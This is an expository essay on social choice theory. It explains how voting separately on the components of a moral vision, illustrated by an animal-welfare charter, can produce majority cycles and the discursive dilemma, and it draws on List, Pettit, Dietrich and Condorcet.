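# Voting on a Moral Vision Piece by Piece: Majority Cycles and the Discursive Dilemma

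## Moral visions, components and majority voting

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing views into one collective decision. Its two best-known founders are the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority voting in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow, who introduced a general approach to combining people's preferences in the twentieth century. The field now covers courts, expert panels and referendums as well as elections. A younger branch, judgment aggregation, concerns groups that must decide several connected questions at once.

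A moral vision raises that kind of problem. It is a person's whole picture of how a community ought to live, including which beings count morally, what people owe them, and which practices must stop or may continue. People who argue about the whole picture seldom come to agree on it, so a group may be tempted to vote on its parts instead. The group decides each question by majority vote, and the answers together make up a vision it can act on.

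There is a reasonable case that people can agree more easily on the parts of a moral vision than on the whole. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how people in a legal dispute who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular, agreeing on the result and a fairly low-level reason for it without settling the deep principle. Constitution-making can work the other way round. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, pointed out that people writing constitutions manage to agree on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" despite sharply different ideas of the good. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 2024) opens with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who had already held that people are "more easily brought to agree in their intermediate principles" than in their ultimate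 standards.

Sunstein and Mill were writing about agreement, though, and groups vote when they cannot agree. One majority can pass the first part of a moral vision and a different majority the second. Evidence that people often agree on particulars does not show whether the results will fit together.

Piecemeal voting is also established practice. Ballotpedia's *Separate vote requirement* lists 32 US state constitutions that require voters to decide separate amendments as separate ballot questions. A related "single-subject rule" confines a measure to one topic. The Brennan Center's *How Much Is Too Much in a Bill or Amendment?* gives the usual rationale that voters should not have to decide whether liking one part of an amendment justifies a yes vote when they oppose another part. Marshfield (2026) reports that courts have recently begun to strike down citizens' initiatives as too broad,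 reasoning that the rule prevents logrolling (bundling several causes so that their combined supporters form a majority) and spares voters "false choices".

The rationale assumes that a voter can say what she wants on one part without knowing what will happen to the others. It also assumes that someone can say where one part ends and the next begins, which judges have found hard. In *Californians for an Open Primary v. McPherson*, the California Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that the state's separate-vote provision limits what the legislature may put to the voters, but rejected the lower court's test for deciding when a measure violates it.

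### A charter with two components

Suppose a small community is writing a charter on its treatment of animals. The charter has two components, that is, two parts that the community decides separately:

- A: Animals should have legal standing (someone may go to court on an animal's behalf).
- B: Animal farming should end.

Each component here is a single proposition that a voter can accept or reject. A package consists of one answer for each component. Two components give four packages: both A and B, A without B, B without A, and neither. Each added component doubles the number, so a charter with ten components has 1,024 possible packages, and one with twenty has more than a million. Much of the appeal of voting on components is that voters can manage ten votes but not a ranking of 1,024 charters.

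The community has three voters. Voter 1 wants both A and B. Voter 2 wants A without B, so she would let people sue over the mistreatment of animals but allow farming to continue. Voter 3 wants neither. These are the voters' ideal packages, the ones each would choose if deciding alone.

A few more terms make it possible to say exactly what can go wrong. The definitions follow List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, a review by one of the founders of the field. The agenda is the set of propositions on which the group must decide, together with their negations. For the charter as it stands, the agenda is

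{A, not-A, B, not-B}.

An agenda can also include compound propositions, which join simpler ones with words like "and", "or" and "if … then". The community might decide whether to accept "if A then B", which says that if animals should have legal standing, then animal farming should end. Somebody who thinks a being with rights in court cannot also be livestock will accept it. Adding this proposition and its negation brings the agenda to six propositions.

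A judgment set is the set of all propositions on the agenda that a voter, or the group, accepts. Voter 2's judgment set on the four-member agenda is {A, not-B}. A judgment set is consistent if everything in it can be true together. Someone who accepts A, accepts "if A then B" and rejects B has an inconsistent judgment set. Majority voting can give the group an inconsistent judgment set even when every voter's judgment set is consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

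A judgment set is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) distinguish failing to accept a proposition from rejecting it. A voter who leaves B blank has made no judgment about animal farming, rather than voting to keep it, so her judgment set is incomplete.

Consistency seems fair to ask of anyone. Completeness is more demanding, since many thoughtful people have no settled view on whether animals should be able to sue. There is a practical reason to ask it of the group, however. If a charter doesn't address farming, farming continues as before, so the community has in effect decided the question without voting on it. Consistency and completeness together also ensure that a voter accepts any proposition on the agenda that her other judgments imply. If she didn't, completeness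 would force her to accept its negation, which would make her inconsistent.

### Majority voting on a single question

On component A alone, each of the three voters says yes or no, so there are eight possible lists of votes. A voting rule must return yes, no or a tie for each list, which makes 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules. Most are absurd, but one still needs some reason for choosing majority rule over the others.

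The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two answers that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both answers alike, and respond positively to changed votes, so that a switch towards an answer never hurts that answer and always breaks a tie in its favour.

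Letting one voter decide everything, instead of using majority voting, treats voters unequally. Requiring two thirds for a yes treats the answers unequally, because it favours whatever happens if the proposal fails. A community may want that for its charter, much as criminal courts presume innocence, but it must then justify protecting the status quo. On a moral question, that justification is often what people disagree about.

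Two other defences of majority rule, both set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, are based on its results instead of its procedure. The older one is Condorcet's jury theorem. If there is a correct answer, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 65 per cent of the time. These assumptions are doubtful for moral questions. Some philosophers deny that such questions have correct answers, and people who took their moral views from the same few teachers or preachers are not independent, so a thousand of their votes may carry little more information than the opinions of those few.

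The other defence of majority rule is that it leaves the fewest voters on the losing side. If all voters have equal stakes, it also gives the greatest total satisfaction. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, the total is greatest if each vote is weighted in proportion to what that voter stands to gain or lose. On component B, a livestock farmer has more to lose than most of her neighbours, but under majority rule her vote counts the same as theirs.

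Even with these reservations, majority voting on one yes/no question is hard to beat. It is also logically safe, since, as List notes, a group that votes on a single proposition, or on several with no logical connection between them, cannot end up with an inconsistent judgment set. The charter's four-member agenda is like this. Whatever the votes on A and B, the outcome is one of the four packages, and all four are consistent. If moral visions could be divided into logically unconnected components like these, the worry about contradictions would go away, though a majority still may not like the package it ends up with.

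### Condorcet's paradox

May's theorem covers a choice between two options. With three, majority rule has a classic problem, which Condorcet described in a 1785 essay that also contains the jury theorem, the classic argument for majority rule. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rank the options x, y and z as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | x | y | z |
| Ben | y | z | x |
| Cleo | z | x | y |

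They vote on the options two at a time. Between x and y, Ana and Cleo prefer x, so x wins two to one. Between y and z, Ana and Ben prefer y, so y wins. Between x and z, Ben and Cleo prefer z, so z wins, even though x beat y and y beat z.

A majority prefers x to y, a majority prefers y to z, and a majority prefers z to x. This pattern is called a majority cycle. Ana prefers x to y and y to z, and she also prefers x to z, so her ranking is transitive. Ben's and Cleo's rankings are transitive too, but the majority's preferences are not. Because of the cycle, the group has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. Whichever option the group adopts, there is another that two of the three people prefer to it.

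A group can hide the cycle by stopping after two votes, but then the order of voting determines the outcome. If the group first votes between x and y, and then between the winner and z, z wins. Starting with y against z leads to x, and starting with z against x leads to y. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three outcomes from the same three rankings.

Three voters can rank three options, without ties, in 216 combinations, and 12 of those, a little under 6 per cent, produce a majority cycle. The share rises with the number of voters and the number of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that large electorates should expect cycles if every combination of rankings is equally likely. Even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Moral opinions are not random, so figures that assume equal likelihood are a poor forecast for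 any actual community. But a moral vision with many components has an enormous number of possible packages. Each package is an option, so majority preference can cycle among them just as it does among x, y and z.

### Judgments and preferences

Ana, Ben and Cleo ranked their options, while the charter's voters have so far only accepted or rejected propositions. List and Pettit describe these as two ways of going beyond May's simple case. A group can face more than two alternatives, or several connected propositions.

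A judgment is an answer to whether something is true or right, which List and Pettit treat as a yes or no without degrees of confidence. A preference is wanting one thing rather than another. Combining a group's judgments can produce a contradiction, while combining its preferences can produce a cycle. The distinction between judgments and preferences is not perfectly sharp, since List allows that "accepting" a proposition could mean desiring it to be true instead of believing it. Still, most voting theory was developed for choices among outcomes such as candidates and policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* observes that this leaves out groups that have to form a common view on connected propositions.

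A moral vision involves both judgments and preferences. Legislators may have to judge whether an end is desirable, whether a policy is the best means to it, and whether to pursue the policy. People considering the animal charter may likewise have to judge whether legal standing would protect animals and whether animals are owed that protection. Whether they would rather have standing without abolition or no charter at all is a matter of preference.

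Preferences here need not be self-interested. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) distinguishes self-interested preferences, which bear on a person's own well-being, from moral preferences, which have to be impartial. A farmer who opposes B to save her income and a neighbour who opposes it because he thinks it unjust to farmers cast the same vote for different kinds of reason. Impartiality does not guarantee agreement. Some philosophers have suggested that fully informed, rational and impartial people would all rank the options alike, which would leave no differing rankings to combine. Adler treats that as an open question, and a community voting on a charter can hardly assume such agreement.

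The two kinds of input also carry different information, since an ideal package shows only a voter's first choice. Voter 1 wants both A and B. If she cannot have both, she might prefer A alone to neither, as a step in the right direction. Or she might prefer neither, because she expects that legal standing without abolition would make farming look respectable and keep it going longer. Her ideal package is consistent with either attitude, and with all six possible rankings of the other three packages. Assuming that voters prefer packages that differ from their ideal on fewer components is, as List and Pettit rightly say, a stipulation that goes beyond the judgments themselves.

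For the same reason, contradictions and cycles need not occur together. List and Pettit constructed a three-judge court whose majority judgments contradict one another, although the judges' rankings of the possible packages yield a Condorcet winner. They also constructed a court whose rankings produce a majority cycle, although its majority judgments are consistent.

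## How majorities can accept A and "if A then B" but reject B

If the community votes only on A (animals should have legal standing) and B (animal farming should end), its charter cannot be inconsistent. Now suppose someone asks for a third vote on "if A then B", the claim that if animals should have legal standing, then animal farming should end.

The three voters have the same ideal packages as before. Voter 1 wants both A and B, and she accepts the conditional. Voter 2 wants A (standing) without B (an end to farming), so she has to reject the conditional. Voter 3 wants neither A nor B. He accepts the conditional, and it is his main reason for opposing A. He wants farming to continue, and he thinks a community that let people sue on behalf of cows could not defend eating them.

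| | A | If A then B | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every vote splits two to one. The community has accepted that animals should have standing and that if they should, farming should end, but it has rejected that farming should end. The group's judgments are inconsistent even though each voter's are consistent, which is known as the discursive dilemma.

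The community could still act on these results by granting standing and leaving farming alone, but it would have trouble explaining its position. In court, a farmer could cite the vote on B, her opponent could cite the votes on A and "if A then B", and both would be quoting the charter accurately.

The contradiction is possible because each majority is a different pair of voters. Voters 1 and 2 accept A, voters 1 and 3 accept the conditional, and voters 2 and 3 reject B. Each voter belongs to only two of the three majorities, so no individual has to hold all three positions at once.

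List and Pettit give a workplace example in which a group unanimously rejects a conclusion that follows from premises its majorities accept. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so every point passes two to one, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

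### Which agendas can produce the contradiction

The charter's trouble comes from the set {A, if A then B, not-B}. This set is minimally inconsistent, meaning that its members cannot all be true together, but the rest can be if any one is dropped. Dropping not-B leaves voter 1's position, dropping the conditional leaves voter 2's, and dropping A leaves voter 3's.

Majority voting can produce an inconsistent set of judgments whenever the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. List credits this result to Dietrich and List (2007) and Nehring and Puppe (2007).

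The charter vote shows how to build a contradiction from any such set. Suppose three voters each reject a different one of three propositions in the set and accept everything else in it. Each voter is consistent, because removing any one member of a minimally inconsistent set leaves a consistent set. Each of the three propositions gets two votes out of three, and any others in the set get all three votes, so the whole inconsistent set passes.

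If more than half the voters accept one proposition and more than half accept another, at least one voter accepts both. That voter is consistent, so the two propositions must be compatible. Three majorities may have no voter in common, so three propositions can each win a majority and still be inconsistent together.

Dietrich (2010), in *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications*, generalizes this count. Each proposition in an inconsistent set has a maximum number of voters who can reject it while it still passes. If these maximums add up to less than the number of voters, at least one voter must accept the entire set whenever all of it passes. No consistent voter can do that, so the group will never accept the entire set. In a community of 101 voters, a proposition can pass by majority with up to 50 people rejecting it. Two propositions can therefore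 both pass with at most 100 rejections in total, so at least one voter must accept both. Three can pass with up to 150 rejections, which is enough for every voter to reject at least one.

With an even number of voters, a proposition and its negation can each get half the votes, which leaves the group without a majority judgment. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, therefore assume an odd number of voters in stating the conditions under which majority voting on a set of propositions is safe.

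The condition makes it fairly easy to check an agenda. On {A, not-A, B, not-B}, the only minimally inconsistent sets are the pairs {A, not-A} and {B, not-B}, which is why voting on the two-component charter could not produce a contradiction. Adding "A and B" creates the set {A, B, not-(A and B)}, which makes a contradiction possible. Rankings make one possible too, because any two of "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "z is better than x" are compatible, but nobody with a transitive ranking can accept all three. Condorcet's cycle among Ana, Ben and Cleo is therefore an instance of the same condition, if we treat each preference as a proposition that a person accepts or rejects.

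The charter's contradiction also depends on voters disagreeing about "if A then B". If they all accepted it, everyone who voted for A would also vote for B, so B would get at least as many votes as A and the contradiction could not arise. But when a conclusion depends on two premises together, a group can agree completely on how the premises and conclusion are connected and still contradict itself, as happens in the legal case that started the modern literature.

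### The court, and who found the problem first

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes her liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it. All three judges accept this rule, and they vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
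| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The defendant wins if the court votes directly on liability, but loses if it votes on the two issues and then applies the law. The American legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the choice between these methods hard because a court can defend either. They favoured having the judges vote on which method to use.

According to Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, many papers wrongly cite a 1986 article by Kornhauser and Sager as the source of this example. That article raised the problem of decisions by several judges but did not yet formulate the paradox. The name "doctrinal paradox" first appeared in a 1992 article by Kornhauser, and the contract case followed in a joint article in 1993. The contract case simplifies the real cases they examined, which were too intricate to be striking.

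Similar examples had appeared earlier. List notes that Vacca gave one in 1921, as Spector pointed out in 2009. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, mention a still earlier version by the nineteenth-century French mathematician Poisson. The most direct forerunner of the general theory was Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, who wrote in 1952 about what he called the logical problem of aggregation. He extended Arrow's questions from preferences to opinions of every sort and, in a passage quoted in *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010), recognized that majority rule could lead to a "forbidden arrangement" of propositions. He disliked axioms and avoided general proofs, so it is hard to say exactly how much he had established. Mongin traces the idea back to Condorcet, who treated a voter's ranking as a list of accepted propositions and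 described the majority's list as an inconsistent system.

The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond courts in 2001 and named it the "discursive dilemma". In 2002 he and List formalised it and proved the field's first impossibility theorem. Their version doesn't require a legal doctrine, a division into premises and conclusion, or even that the votes take place at the same meeting. In one of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and in September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Each decision may look sensible when it is made, but the third can still conflict with the first two. A community that adopts its charter clause by clause over several years faces the same problem.

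The doctrinal paradox is a disagreement between two procedures, one that votes on the premises and one that votes on the conclusion, while the discursive dilemma is an inconsistency among the majority's judgments. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. The difference is easy to miss in the court because both occur there for exactly the same patterns of votes.

Mongin thinks the difference between the legal doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma matters, and complains that later researchers mostly abandoned the former. The doctrinal paradox at least suggests possible solutions, because its definition includes two procedures to choose between. It also preserves the special status of legal doctrine. Judges normally apply the law as a fixed rule, but in the discursive version they vote on the rule as one more proposition. Dietrich and Mongin concede that lawyers have some reason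 to object to this.

For a moral vision, the objection has much less force. The community has no authoritative rule connecting legal standing to farming, and the connection is as controversial as anything else on the ballot. It is also not obvious which propositions are the premises, so anyone proposing a rule that labels some of them as premises must first justify the label. Voter 1 reasons from A to B, while Voter 3 starts from his support for farming and reasons back to rejecting A. The community can restore consistency by accepting B, rejecting the conditional or rejecting A, and each of these overrules a majority of the same size.

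### What "if" means

The puzzle might arise only because classical logic treats "if A then B" as a material conditional, which means only that A is false or B is true. On this reading, anyone who rejects A must accept the conditional, whatever they think about the connection between A and B, and anyone who rejects the conditional must accept A and reject B.

People rarely use "if" in its material sense. Dietrich observes that, in this sense, "if the sun stops shining then we burn" is true because the sun does not stop shining. A voter who opposes legal standing for animals would likewise count as accepting "if animals should have standing, then farming should end", even if she found the inference ridiculous.

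*A generalised model of judgment aggregation* (Dietrich 2004) describes two readings of "if A then B" that are closer to ordinary speech. A strict conditional holds when B is true in every possible situation in which A is true. A subjunctive conditional holds when B is true in every situation that resembles the actual one apart from the change needed to make A true. On either reading, a voter can reject the conditional whatever she thinks about A and B, even if she accepts both. For example, someone who wants legal standing for animals because they suffer, and an end to farming because of its effect on the climate, can deny that the first is a reason for the second.

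The reading of the conditional greatly affects how many positions are open to a voter. Yes-or-no answers to A, B and the conditional can combine in eight ways. On the material reading, four of these are consistent, one for each package of answers to A and B. On the strict and subjunctive readings, seven are consistent, all except the combination of A, "if A then B" and not-B.

The majority produced that remaining combination, so the charter example still holds, but it now depends on whether voter 3 accepts the conditional. If he rejected it, as the subjunctive reading allows, a majority would reject it too, and could then consistently accept A and reject B. But voter 3 sincerely accepts the conditional and uses it to reason his way to opposing A. The sceptic is right that a ballot should ask people about the link instead of inferring their answer from their vote on A. Asking them will sometimes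 remove the contradiction and sometimes confirm it.

The reading of "if" makes a bigger difference to the alternatives to majority rule. A quota rule gives each proposition its own threshold, the number of votes it needs to pass. Dietrich looked at agendas made up of simple propositions and conditionals between them. With subjunctive conditionals, he proved that a quota rule always gives consistent results if and only if, for every conditional on the agenda,

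threshold for B ≤ threshold for A + threshold for "if A then B" − number of voters.

A community of 101 could require 76 votes for A, 76 for "if A then B" and 51 for B. If the first two pass, at least 76 + 76 − 101 = 51 people accept both. Those people, being consistent, also accept B, so B passes. Simple majority voting doesn't guarantee this, because the first two could each pass with 51 votes while only 51 + 51 − 101 = 1 person accepts both, far fewer than the 51 needed to pass B.

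With material conditionals, only one quota rule guarantees consistent results, and it is absurd. It requires unanimous support for A but only a single vote for B and a single vote for the conditional. If the agenda contains a chain, such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", no quota rule guarantees consistency. This is because rejecting the material conditional "if A then B" amounts to asserting A and not-B. Under the 76-76-51 rule, the community might well reject both A and the conditional, which is coherent on the subjunctive reading but contradictory on the material one.

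Dietrich concludes that the apparent need to give up voting on propositions separately often arises only from reading "if" as the material conditional. He is right about quota rules, but the quotas required have considerable drawbacks. High thresholds favour the status quo. Thresholds also cannot rise along a chain of reasons. In one of Dietrich's examples, ten people vote on a three-step chain. Each conditional needs eight votes, and the propositions at successive steps need eight, six and four, so the last proposition can pass even if six of the ten people oppose it. If two propositions are supposed to imply each other, they must have the same threshold, and the conditionals that link them need unanimity.

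Charters often use another kind of conditional, which imposes a duty once some condition is met. For example, if animals have standing, the community must end farming. The condition is that animals have standing, whereas A is only the claim that they should. A community can consistently hold that animals should have standing, that farming must end once they have it, and that farming need not end yet. On this reading, the contradiction arises only when the charter comes into force, because animals will then have standing and the duty will apply while the vote against B is still in effect.

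The duty can also cover the whole conditional, so that it ought to be the case that farming ends if animals have standing. On the usual assumption that anything implied by what ought to be the case ought also to be the case, A and this broader duty immediately imply B. Dietrich notes that logicians who study obligation disagree about which form better represents a conditional commitment. If drafters leave the choice open, voters may agree to different things.

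### How often the votes conflict

The contradiction may be too rare to worry about. The simplest way to estimate its frequency is to assume that each voter picks one of the four packages at random, with equal chances, and to read the conditional materially, so that a voter's package determines their vote on it. Three voters can then choose packages in 64 ways. The contradiction arises only when one voter wants both A and B, one wants only A, and one wants neither. Those packages can be assigned in six ways, so the chance is 6/64, or about 9 per cent.

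The probability that majorities accept A and "if A then B" but reject B rises with the number of voters and levels off at one quarter. Only voters who want A without B reject the conditional, so about three quarters of a large group will accept it, and it is almost certain to pass. The votes on A and on B are independent, and each has an even chance of passing, so A passes and B fails a quarter of the time.

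An even split is a special case. Suppose instead that 3/7 of a large population want both A and B, 2/7 want A only and 2/7 want neither. Then 5/7 accept A, 5/7 accept the conditional and 4/7 reject B. All three shares are above one half, so if voters come independently from this population, the law of large numbers implies that the probability of a contradiction tends to 1 as the number of voters grows. It is about 21 per cent with three voters and about 93 per cent with 101.

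If nobody wants B without A, and the number of voters is odd, the contradiction occurs exactly when none of the other three packages (both, A only, or neither) has a majority. This is because A passes unless a majority wants neither, B fails unless a majority wants both, and "if A then B" passes unless a majority wants A only. So a community that splits three ways over its charter, with no majority for any version, should expect its separate votes to contradict each other. Such communities are also the most likely to try voting on components.

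List (2002) calculated these probabilities for the court in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, and published a later version as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List 2005). The figures also apply to the charter if A replaces "valid contract", not-B replaces "breach", and "A without B" replaces "liable". The table gives some of his 2002 results in those terms. The left side shows the chance that a voter wants each package, and the right side shows the chance of a contradiction.

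| Both | A only | B only | Neither | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 25% | 26% | 24% | 25% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 54% |
| 27% | 24% | 24% | 25% | 10% | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| 25% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 11% | 32% | 71% | over 99% |
| 33% | 33% | 1% | 33% | 22% | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 51% | 9% | 20% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 26% |

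The second and third rows differ by at most two percentage points in any column on the left. Yet as the number of voters grows, the probability of a contradiction goes to 1 in the second row and to 0 in the third, because the expected vote against B is 51 per cent in the second and 49 per cent in the third. List proved that, in general, this probability goes to 1 if the expected shares give each of the three clashing propositions a majority, and to 0 if at least one share is below a half. The figure of one quarter applies to a population exactly on the boundary between these cases.

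This result also depends on the material reading. If voters are equally likely to hold any of the seven positions that the subjunctive reading allows, only about 3/7 of them accept A, 3/7 accept the conditional and 3/7 reject B. None of these is a majority, so the chance of the contradiction tends to 0 as the number of voters grows. The example with unequal shares depends less on the material reading. If everyone who wants both A and B accepts the conditional, and more than a quarter of those who want neither accept it too, the chance of the contradiction still tends to 1.

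List's results suggest that even competent voters can produce this inconsistency. Suppose the correct answer is to accept A and reject B, and each voter has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right about each. In a large group, the majority will almost certainly be right on both questions. But only 36 per cent of voters will be right about both, and only those voters reject "if A then B". The majority therefore accepts A and "if A then B" but rejects B.

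The same thing happens whenever voters' competence on each question lies between 50 per cent and about 71 per cent, the square root of one half. Above that level the contradiction vanishes as the group grows, and it also vanishes if any of the other three packages is the correct one. To avoid the contradiction when a conclusion depends on more premises, voters need to be right more often, about 79 per cent of the time with three premises and about 93 per cent with ten. These thresholds apply to moral questions only if those questions have right answers.

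List assumes in these calculations that a voter's chance of being right about one question does not depend on whether she is right about the other. He points out that strong dependence makes the contradiction much less likely, and perfect dependence rules it out. He also assumes that all voters have the same chances of being right and decide independently, which is as doubtful here as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

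Liu and Xia partly address this with a model in which voters' underlying leanings can differ and be correlated in any way, and only the random variation around those leanings must be independent. They asked how likely a contradiction is in the worst case, when an adversary chooses each voter's leaning from a permitted range. Under mild conditions, there are only four possibilities: the probability is zero, it shrinks exponentially with the number of voters, it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number, or it does not shrink towards zero. The theorem covers any number of premises, any logical link between premises and conclusion, and any quota rule. It does not give the probability for a particular community, because that depends on how its members lean.

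Data on that are scarce. Liu and Xia observe that the classic settings for the problem, such as courts, make few decisions and keep many of their records private. A similar inconsistency has appeared at least once outside the courts, in an unpublished opinion poll by Habisch, List and Schmidpeter that Dietrich mentions. The poll asked whether a low birth rate threatens the economy, whether more immigration is needed, and whether the first would justify the second.

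List also compared the contradiction with Condorcet's cycles and found that, as a group grows, the contradiction can become more likely while cycles become less likely. In his model, the chance of a cycle tends to 0 if each voter is even slightly more likely to put the best of three options first than to put either of the others first. But if voters have similarly modest competence in judging two premises, and both premises are true, the chance of a contradiction tends to 1. Researchers have found few convincing cycles in large electorates, which he took as some support. His comparison, though, concerns three options and voters who are all looking for the same right answer. Even the two-component charter has four packages, and its voters may want different things.

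## Majority cycles when the components depend on each other

The votes on the charter show what each voter accepts, but not how they rank the packages other than their ideal one. Suppose all three voters now rank all four packages.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | both | A only | neither | B only |
| Voter 2 | A only | neither | both | B only |
| Voter 3 | neither | both | A only | B only |

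Everyone puts "B only" last, because without legal standing nobody could go to court on the animals' behalf to enforce a ban on farming. Voter 1 sees legal standing without a ban as a step in the right direction. Voter 2 would rather have no charter than lose farming. Voter 3 wants no charter, and he thinks legal standing without a ban is the worst option apart from "B only", since every farm would carry on under the threat of a lawsuit.

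Voters 1 and 3 prefer "both" to "A only", voters 1 and 2 prefer "A only" to "neither", and voters 2 and 3 prefer "neither" to "both". This is a majority cycle, so the charter has no Condorcet winner. Whichever package the community adopts, two of its three members would prefer some other package.

The cycle depends on the voters' second choices. With their favourites fixed and "B only" in last place, each voter can order the two middle packages in two ways. Of the eight possible combinations, two produce a cycle and six produce a Condorcet winner. For example, if voter 3 preferred the half measure to the full charter, "A only" would beat every other package, even though the votes on A, "if A then B" and B could still contradict each other.

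### Rankings as judgments

Like the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo, these amount to judgments on propositions of the form "x is better than y". The judgments on the three packages in the cycle are as follows:

| | "A only" is better than "neither" | "Both" is better than "A only" | "Both" is better than "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no |
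| Majority | yes | yes | no |

This table has the same entries as the one for A, "if A then B" and B, because the questions correspond. Asking whether "A only" is better than "neither" is roughly asking whether standing is worth having. Asking whether "both" is better than "A only" is asking whether farming should end once animals have standing. Anyone who answers yes to both questions must, by transitivity, also prefer "both" to "neither", just as anyone who accepts A and "if A then B" must, by logic, accept B.

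List explored this link between rankings and judgments with Pettit in 2004 and with Dietrich in 2007. Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2018) fits both problems into one framework. Voters answer yes or no to a list of questions, and a constraint determines which combinations are rational. A paradox occurs when every voter's answers satisfy the constraint but the majority's answers violate it. In the contract case the constraint is the legal rule, and for rankings it is mainly transitivity.

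Grandi proved a counterpart of the condition on minimally inconsistent sets. When every voter's judgments satisfy a constraint, the majority outcome is guaranteed to satisfy it exactly when the constraint is equivalent to a set of "or" statements with at most two parts each. Transitivity requires a statement with three parts: "x is not better than y, or y is not better than z, or x is better than z." The logic of the charter also requires three: "not A, or not 'if A then B', or B."

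However, a group choosing a charter needs only one package that no other package beats, not a complete ranking. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) treats these as separate constraints and gives an example with five options, in which three form a cycle but a fourth remains unbeaten. Such a cycle doesn't prevent a group from choosing an unbeaten option, but the charter's cycle does, because it includes every package except the one that all three voters put last.

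The US House of Representatives may have faced the charter's cycle in August 1846. It was considering a $2 million appropriation to help President Polk negotiate a territorial settlement with Mexico, and an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, that would ban slavery in any land acquired. Members could approve the money with the ban, approve it without the ban, or do nothing. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker analysed the episode using the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of 172 members' preferences. If A is the money and B is the ban, 66 members ranked the three packages as voter 2 did, about 52 as voter 1 did, and 39 as voter 3 did.

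On these figures, the money with the ban beat the money alone by 93 to 79, the money alone beat doing nothing by about 129 to 42, and doing nothing beat the money with the ban by 107 to 65. Riker inferred each faction's ranking, and Brams and his co-authors split two small factions evenly where the ranking was uncertain, so the cycle is only as reliable as those judgments. But none of the margins is close, so small errors would not remove the cycle.

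### The voter's difficulty

A voter has separable preferences if what she wants on each component does not depend on how the other components are decided. Otherwise her preferences are nonseparable. Voter 2's preferences are separable because she wants animals to have standing whether or not farming ends, and she wants farming to continue whether or not they have standing. Voter 1 wants farming to end if animals get standing, but not if they don't. What Voter 3 wants on each component depends on how the other is decided.

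You can spot some nonseparable rankings by comparing the first and last choices. A voter with separable preferences must rank the exact opposite of her favourite package last, because it gets every component wrong. Voter 1's favourite is "both", so if her preferences were separable, her last choice would be "neither", but it is "B only".

*Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter on referendums, uses a stricter definition that also covers groups of components. Its example is a dessert made from chocolate syrup, milk and ice cream. Someone may want each ingredient regardless of the others. But if she can have only one of syrup and milk, she may choose syrup when there is ice cream and milk when there isn't. The weaker definition is enough for voting on one component at a time.

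Suppose voter 1 has to vote on B before she knows whether A will pass. If B passes, she gets either "both", her favourite, or "B only", her last choice. If B fails, she gets either "A only" or "neither", her second and third choices. Although her ranking of the packages is clear, whether she wants B to pass depends on whether A passes.

She could try to estimate the chance that A will pass, but Ahn and Oliveros (2010) show in *Combinatorial Voting* why this is harder than it sounds. Her vote on B matters only if it is decisive, meaning that the other two voters split on B, so she needs the chance that A passes in that case. That chance may differ from A's overall chance of passing, because people who split on B may vote on A in a predictable way.

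Real voters seem to simplify by being optimistic. In the laboratory experiments in *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda* (Grandi, Lang and colleagues, 2022), people voting on a nonseparable issue tended to choose the answer that could lead to their best outcome, even if it could also lead to their worst. An optimistic voter 1 therefore votes yes on B.

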